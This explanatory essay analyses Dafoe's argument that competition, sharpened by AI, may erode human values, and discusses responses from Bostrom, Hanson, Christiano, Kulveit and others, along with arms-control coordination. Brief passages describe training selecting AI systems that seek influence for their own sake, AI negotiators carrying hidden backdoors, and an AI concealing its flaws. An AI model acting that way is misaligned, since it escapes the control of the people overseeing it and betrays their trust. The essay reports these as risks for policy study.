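A race can be one episode in a longer process of value erosion. A trap closely matches the part of that process in which competitors sacrifice something they still value. The fish farmers all still want clean water and would gladly sign an enforceable agreement to keep their filters on. Selection is different because if farmers who had never cared about the lake bought out the others, nobody left in business would feel trapped.

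### Three earlier arguments

Dafoe credits three writers with earlier versions of the idea of value erosion. They were mostly concerned with selection, and none of their arguments depends on rivalry between states.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) is the closest to Dafoe's idea. Bostrom asked whether evolution would keep favoring the things that make life worth living. Humor, music and play may have survived so far partly because they helped people show off their abilities to mates and allies. Future digital minds might have more efficient ways to prove their abilities, and those that spent time on humor, music and play could lose out to those that only worked. Bostrom also considered the possibility that the most competitive systems would not be conscious at all.

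In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how selection during AI development could produce "greedy patterns". Developers train an AI system by trying many variations and keeping what scores well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake may score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Training could therefore favor such systems even if nobody wanted them. The result would look much like the misaligned AI that Dafoe's 2018 agenda lists as a separate risk.

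The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of human brains. Employers can copy the best workers as often as they like, so wages fall to roughly the cost of running an em. Most ems are copies of a few hundred very productive people, and they spend most of their waking lives at work. Dafoe cites the book as a scenario in which most value that is not adapted to market competition disappears. Hanson set out mainly to forecast what such a world would be like. He does not stress the loss, and he thinks most ems would find their lives worth living.

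In Bostrom's and Hanson's scenarios, selection acts on minds that someone can copy and modify at will. As Assadi notes, such minds could evolve rapidly. Countries do not copy themselves, and selection among them may be much slower.

### How slow selection can be

A simple calculation, which is not Dafoe's, illustrates how fast this selection can work. Suppose two economies start out the same size. The first grows at 5% a year and the second at 4.5%, because it spends more on things its people value and invests less. After 100 years, the second economy's share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to about 38%. After 500 years, it is about 8%.

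In absolute terms, the second country's economy grows to more than 80 times its starting size after a century. Its smaller share is a problem if the first country can use its greater wealth to conquer or coerce it, or if both need something in fixed supply, such as land. Without conquest, a country could accept slower growth for the sake of its values for centuries before it became insignificant.

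The value must also slow the country's growth for the disadvantage to build up over time as premise 2 requires. If the second country gave up a tenth of its output each year but still grew at 5%, it would always have 90% as much left over as its rival, and its share of what the two have left over would stay at about 47%.

AI could shorten these periods. If it raised both growth rates tenfold, to 50% and 45%, the second country's share would fall to 8% in about 70 years.

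War can act much faster than these other processes, as Japan discovered, but it may have become a weaker force. Wiblin objected that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbors, does not choose its housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but added that people can still win domestic arguments by warning that their country is losing ground to an adversary.

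Assadi gives two reasons why the present calm could be temporary. The first is that people are now far richer than they need to be to survive, so countries can afford costly habits. He suggests that one of these is restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. If growth eventually stops and populations catch up, countries will have less to spare. The second is that technology now changes so fast that by the time one set of institutions has begun to spread, a new technology has changed which institutions do best. If technology stagnates, the most competitive institutions could have time to replace the others. This second argument implies that rapid progress in AI would weaken selection among institutions while it lasted, unless AI sped up competition by just as much.

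### Competing now and spending later

Christiano has also given a reason to doubt value erosion. *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019) applies an idea from game theory to competition between people and AI systems with different goals. In some games, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could "steal" it and win instead. Christiano argued that people could similarly copy an AI's plan for gaining wealth and power, since these are useful for almost any purpose, and decide later what to use them for. People who start with 99% of the world's resources should then end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

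In the example of the two economies, the second country could put off its extra spending, grow at 5% and keep its half. It would still care about the same things and could enjoy them once the competition was over. If this worked for everyone, competition would delay what people value without destroying it.

Christiano called this an assumption and listed many ways it could fail. Some values cannot be put off until the competition ends. People have to stay alive and healthy throughout it, and an AI that does not need people can avoid spending resources on that. Some strategies also suit some values better than others. An actor that does not mind a catastrophe can make threats that a more humane rival would not want to copy. And people can only match an AI's plan if they have equally capable AI systems of their own that really pursue what people want.

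The competition Dafoe describes has no endpoint, so a country that postpones what it values may never reach a point when it can safely pursue it. Assadi points out that competition can also change what actors want, so they may choose differently even if they later get the chance to choose freely. A government might suspend civil liberties during a rivalry and intend to restore them afterward, but if the rivalry lasted 50 years, the decision would fall to people who had grown up without those liberties.

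## Whether the outcome would be bad and whether it could be prevented

Over the past two centuries, states and companies have competed hard, and most people have become richer, healthier and freer. This counts against premise 3, that what wins the competition differs from what is good. Dafoe calls this a common objection to value erosion, and adds that those who raise it usually see history as the work of key decision makers, such as the American Founding Fathers.

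### Why competition has gone along with progress

Dafoe replies that the spread of farming did not clearly improve people's lives, and that the trend toward better lives is only about two hundred years old. He explains this trend by the value of human labor. Once industry and knowledge economies made national power depend on educated, free and supportive citizens, competition gave governments a reason to treat people well. AI could remove that reason if it replaces more labor than it assists and lets governments manage without their citizens' support.

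The farming example shows that a technological revolution can leave people worse off, but one bad case and one good one are too few to show which AI will resemble. The argument therefore depends mostly on Dafoe's explanation of the good case, that education and freedom were economically useful, and this explanation works better for education than for freedom. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer South Korea and Taiwan as supporting examples, because they think autocratic governments' investment in education and the rule of law helped to bring about democracy there two generations later. But the Soviet Union became a great industrial power with workers who were educated but not free, and China now competes in advanced technology under one-party rule. If freedom has depended less on its economic usefulness than Dafoe supposes, AI also threatens it less.

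### Whether labor is losing its value

Dafoe's reply leads to testable predictions. Wages should take a shrinking share of national income. Governments should get more of their revenue from AI and less from taxing workers, and should need fewer people in their armies, police forces and offices. The hardest prediction to test is that governments in this position will treat their citizens worse and will not fall behind rivals that treat theirs well.

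There was little sign of the first change in early 2025, when Kulveit and colleagues wrote that workers had received around 60% of US output for over a century. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that the best AI agent could fully automate only 2.5% of a sample of real computer-based projects, from fields such as architecture and video game development. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is a poor guide to what they can do now. It also doesn't measure how many workers employers still need.

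Rising wages would not refute Dafoe's argument. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the work of two economists, in which AI takes over one task after another. Wages grow at first because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything, so wages alone would give little warning.

Kulveit and colleagues also point to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. People who pay no taxes tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. These states are probably the closest existing test of Dafoe's reply, and the results are mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that established institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them, although even an oil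 state needs people to serve as soldiers and police.

### Two accounts of how people could lose influence

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse concede more to the objection from history than Dafoe does. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they write that competition without coercion has been a major force for progress, because it makes products cheaper and favors ideas that are true or useful. They cite Dafoe's unpublished 2019 notes, "Value Erosion", but describe a narrower process in which people voluntarily hand over one task after another to more competent AI systems, until people collectively have lost much of their influence over society.

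MacAskill and Moorhouse also show how a small lead could become decisive, which Dafoe's account does not explain. In the earlier example of two economies, one fell behind because it grew more slowly. But if growth keeps accelerating, they point out, a country can fall further behind even while following the same path as the leader. Suppose an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and one country is one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is then e^(2t+1) times as large as the other's, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. A country that paused once to protect a value would therefore keep falling further behind, at least until physical limits slowed the leader down.

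MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe an opposing force. As people get richer, they tend to spend a larger share of their wealth on safety and become less willing to risk what they have. If AI makes people rich before it becomes very dangerous, they may compete more cautiously.

Kulveit and colleagues explain in more detail why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but institutions also need people to function. A government depends on taxpayers and on soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders. If AI does their work, the government can ignore them. Culture also depends on people. Communities that adopted very destructive beliefs tended to fail, which limited how far those beliefs could spread, but AI systems could keep spreading them without human communities.

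This account also casts doubt on Dafoe's assumption that competition is easier to restrain inside a country. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use those profits to influence laws and public opinion. If the government instead taxes these companies and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the government for that income, while the government no longer needs them.

### Who would be left in charge

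*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that this process would probably not disempower everyone. People would still own the companies and machines, so they would receive the profits even if nobody earned a wage. If AI systems somehow came to earn their own money, governments could tax it. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies should also be able to see the danger coming and agree to avoid it, unless AI systems were working against them. The post concludes that a small group is more likely to end up with enormous wealth and power. It puts the disempowerment of all humans, with AI that does what its developers intend, at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power.

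This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but it does little to weaken premise 3. A world in which a few dozen people keep their influence and billions lose theirs would be bad by most standards. The post's other argument, that AI that faithfully serves people might make better decisions than they do, is more damaging because it means handing decisions over could be good for them. Anyone defending premise 3 therefore has to show that the decisions would get worse, not just that AI would be making them.

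Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding toward catastrophe, with each change reinforcing the next and no meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organize against AI before or during its spread, which could slow the process or change its direction. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think AI-run surveillance and policing could make protest ineffective. If both are right, opposition is more likely to work if it comes while governments still need people.

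### Why rival states find it hard to agree

People might see all this coming and still fail to prevent it. Premise 4 is strongest for great powers, which exist under anarchy, meaning that no authority above them can enforce a promise. Each state's last resort is therefore force. A state that arms itself to feel safer makes its neighbors feel less safe, and they arm in turn. Agreeing about the goal is not enough to stop this. Almost everyone thinks nuclear war would be terrible, but, as Dafoe points out, governments have been unable to reduce the world's nuclear arsenal to even a few hundred weapons.

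Inspections could build trust, but they create what Dafoe, following the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, calls the transparency-security trade-off. Suppose two countries agree to limit how much computing power they use to train AI. Inspectors have to see enough of each country's data centers to confirm that it is complying, but what they see might help the other country copy its models or attack its computers. A country that intends to comply may therefore refuse inspection, and its rival cannot tell whether it intends to cheat.

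In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe suggested that AI might help with the related problem of negotiating without giving away secrets. Each side's AI could negotiate inside a sealed system that reveals only the final deal. But he also warned that someone could hide a backdoor in an AI system, a trigger that completely changes its behavior and may be very hard to find. Because of this risk, each side would have to trust the AI negotiators as well as the deal.

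Dafoe's chapter summarizes a comparison that he and Zaidi made in 2021 between AI and nuclear weapons. They identified six reasons why military uses of AI are likely to be harder to control.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Easier to separate from peaceful uses | Dangerous and beneficial uses overlap more |
| Value outside the military | Smaller | Much greater, especially for the economy and science |
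| Spread | Fewer countries have the means | Knowledge and equipment are spread much more widely |
| Understanding the risks | Easier | Harder |
| Verification and control | Tests and missiles are visible, and fuel and centrifuges are bottlenecks | Cyberweapons are hard to see, and computer chips have many peaceful uses |
| Gain from further progress | Small once a state can reliably strike back | May stay large |

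The last row matters most for value erosion. If extra weapons would add little to its security, a country can stop building them and spend the money on things its people value. Dafoe cites China, which kept fewer than 300 warheads for nearly six decades. China has since gone well beyond that number, so even nuclear competition may not level off as reliably as he thought. If being ahead in AI keeps bringing an advantage, states will never reach a point where they can safely stop competing.

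Chips may be a better means of control than the table suggests. Dafoe reports that the United States blocked exports of advanced Dutch chipmaking machines to China. But the United States did this to weaken China, and using the same bottleneck to restrain both countries would require an agreement that they have not made.

### Whether coordination is necessary and sufficient

In the interview, Dafoe called global coordination "almost a necessary and sufficient condition" for AI to go well. He had said much the same in 2018 about having the right institutions.

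Dafoe argues that coordination is sufficient by imagining a world in which developers have only 90% solved alignment. They know that their systems behave well within certain limits and cannot be trusted beyond them. A coordinated world could keep its use of AI within those limits. To argue that coordination is also necessary, he imagines that developers have solved alignment completely but the great powers are still rivals. Each has powerful AI that faithfully serves its own side, and the world still faces wars and nuclear brinkmanship.

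The argument that coordination would be enough depends on people knowing where the limits are and acting with "wisdom and prudence", which coordination does not guarantee. If an AI system concealed its flaws, a united world could make the same mistake everywhere at once. Dafoe also acknowledges that cooperation can harm those it leaves out. Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, gave the example of factory farming, in which people have prospered together at the expense of animals that cannot bargain. Governments could likewise reach a stable agreement that served their citizens badly.

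The objection from history also applies to the claim that coordination is necessary, because life improved enormously over the past two centuries without anything close to global coordination. Dafoe can answer that AI will make people's labor less valuable and so end the conditions that made this improvement possible, but then the claim depends on that prediction being right. An agreement among the few states and companies that lead in AI might also be enough for a while, though it would have to expand as the technology spread.

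### The danger of ending competition

Dafoe admits that any political solution to anarchy carries "significant risks", including excessive centralization and, at worst, global totalitarianism. AI would increase this danger because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, even a dictator now relies on supporters who can desert, while a loyal automated army and bureaucracy never would. They add that a world government would have no competitors and its constitution could last for an extremely long time.

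Dafoe's reply to the objection from history makes this problem worse for him, because the more convincing his reason to fear competition is, the more reason there is to fear an authority powerful enough to end it. If AI means that rulers no longer need public support, the rulers of a world government wouldn't need it either, and their citizens would have no other country to flee to.

He suggests less drastic institutions, such as an impartial body that checks whether countries are keeping an agreement, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Such a body has little power to abuse. But a treaty protects only the values it covers. A limit on training runs might make AI safer, but it would not stop countries from sacrificing privacy or equality to get ahead. To stop value erosion in general, governments would need either many treaties or one authority with very broad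 powers. Many treaties seem much safer, though governments would have to overcome anarchy again for each one.

### Whether a slow loss gives people time

Value erosion is gradual, so people may have time to notice it and respond, but Dafoe worries that it may not attract enough attention. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful and recommends leaving most of the work until the problem appears, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that by then the people who want to resist may have lost much of their power. They propose tracking the change early, for example by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much of the economy AI accounts for, counted separately from labor and capital.

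A gradual change may also take little calendar time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people still think and negotiate at their usual speed. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the United States would have chosen a much riskier course with only 24 hours to decide.

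The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) gives another reason not to wait. It warns that there is much less room for restraint once developers have released a capability or nuclear planners have adopted it. It describes an April 2026 meeting at Asilomar, California, that was part of an effort to bring AI companies together with governments and weapons experts before either happens.

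### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies tested whether coordination was possible by publishing an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. This is close to Dafoe's argument, and it comes from people who feel the pressure themselves. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 employee signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

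The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause. They asked for the ability to slow down later, which is much easier for competitors to support than slowing down now.

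Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in the same week that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but that statement doesn't commit his company to anything. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, while AI advances very quickly. If he is right, a government could agree with the letter and still act too late.

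However, the US government had already shown that it could restrain individual companies. According to Fortune (2026), export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

These events support Dafoe's view that a government can restrain competitors at home more easily than rival states can restrain one another. A US law could make every American company slow down at once, and the companies would keep their lead if foreign rivals were far enough behind. If the rivals were close, the government would face the same pressure the companies now describe. The letter requested international tools for that situation, and its signatories said these tools did not yet exist.

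The timing of the letter is also relevant to Dafoe's worry about attention. Axios attributed the growing support for a slowdown to a summer of extraordinary and unsettling leaps in AI capabilities. A slow loss of privacy or equality may never produce similarly dramatic events that build support for action.
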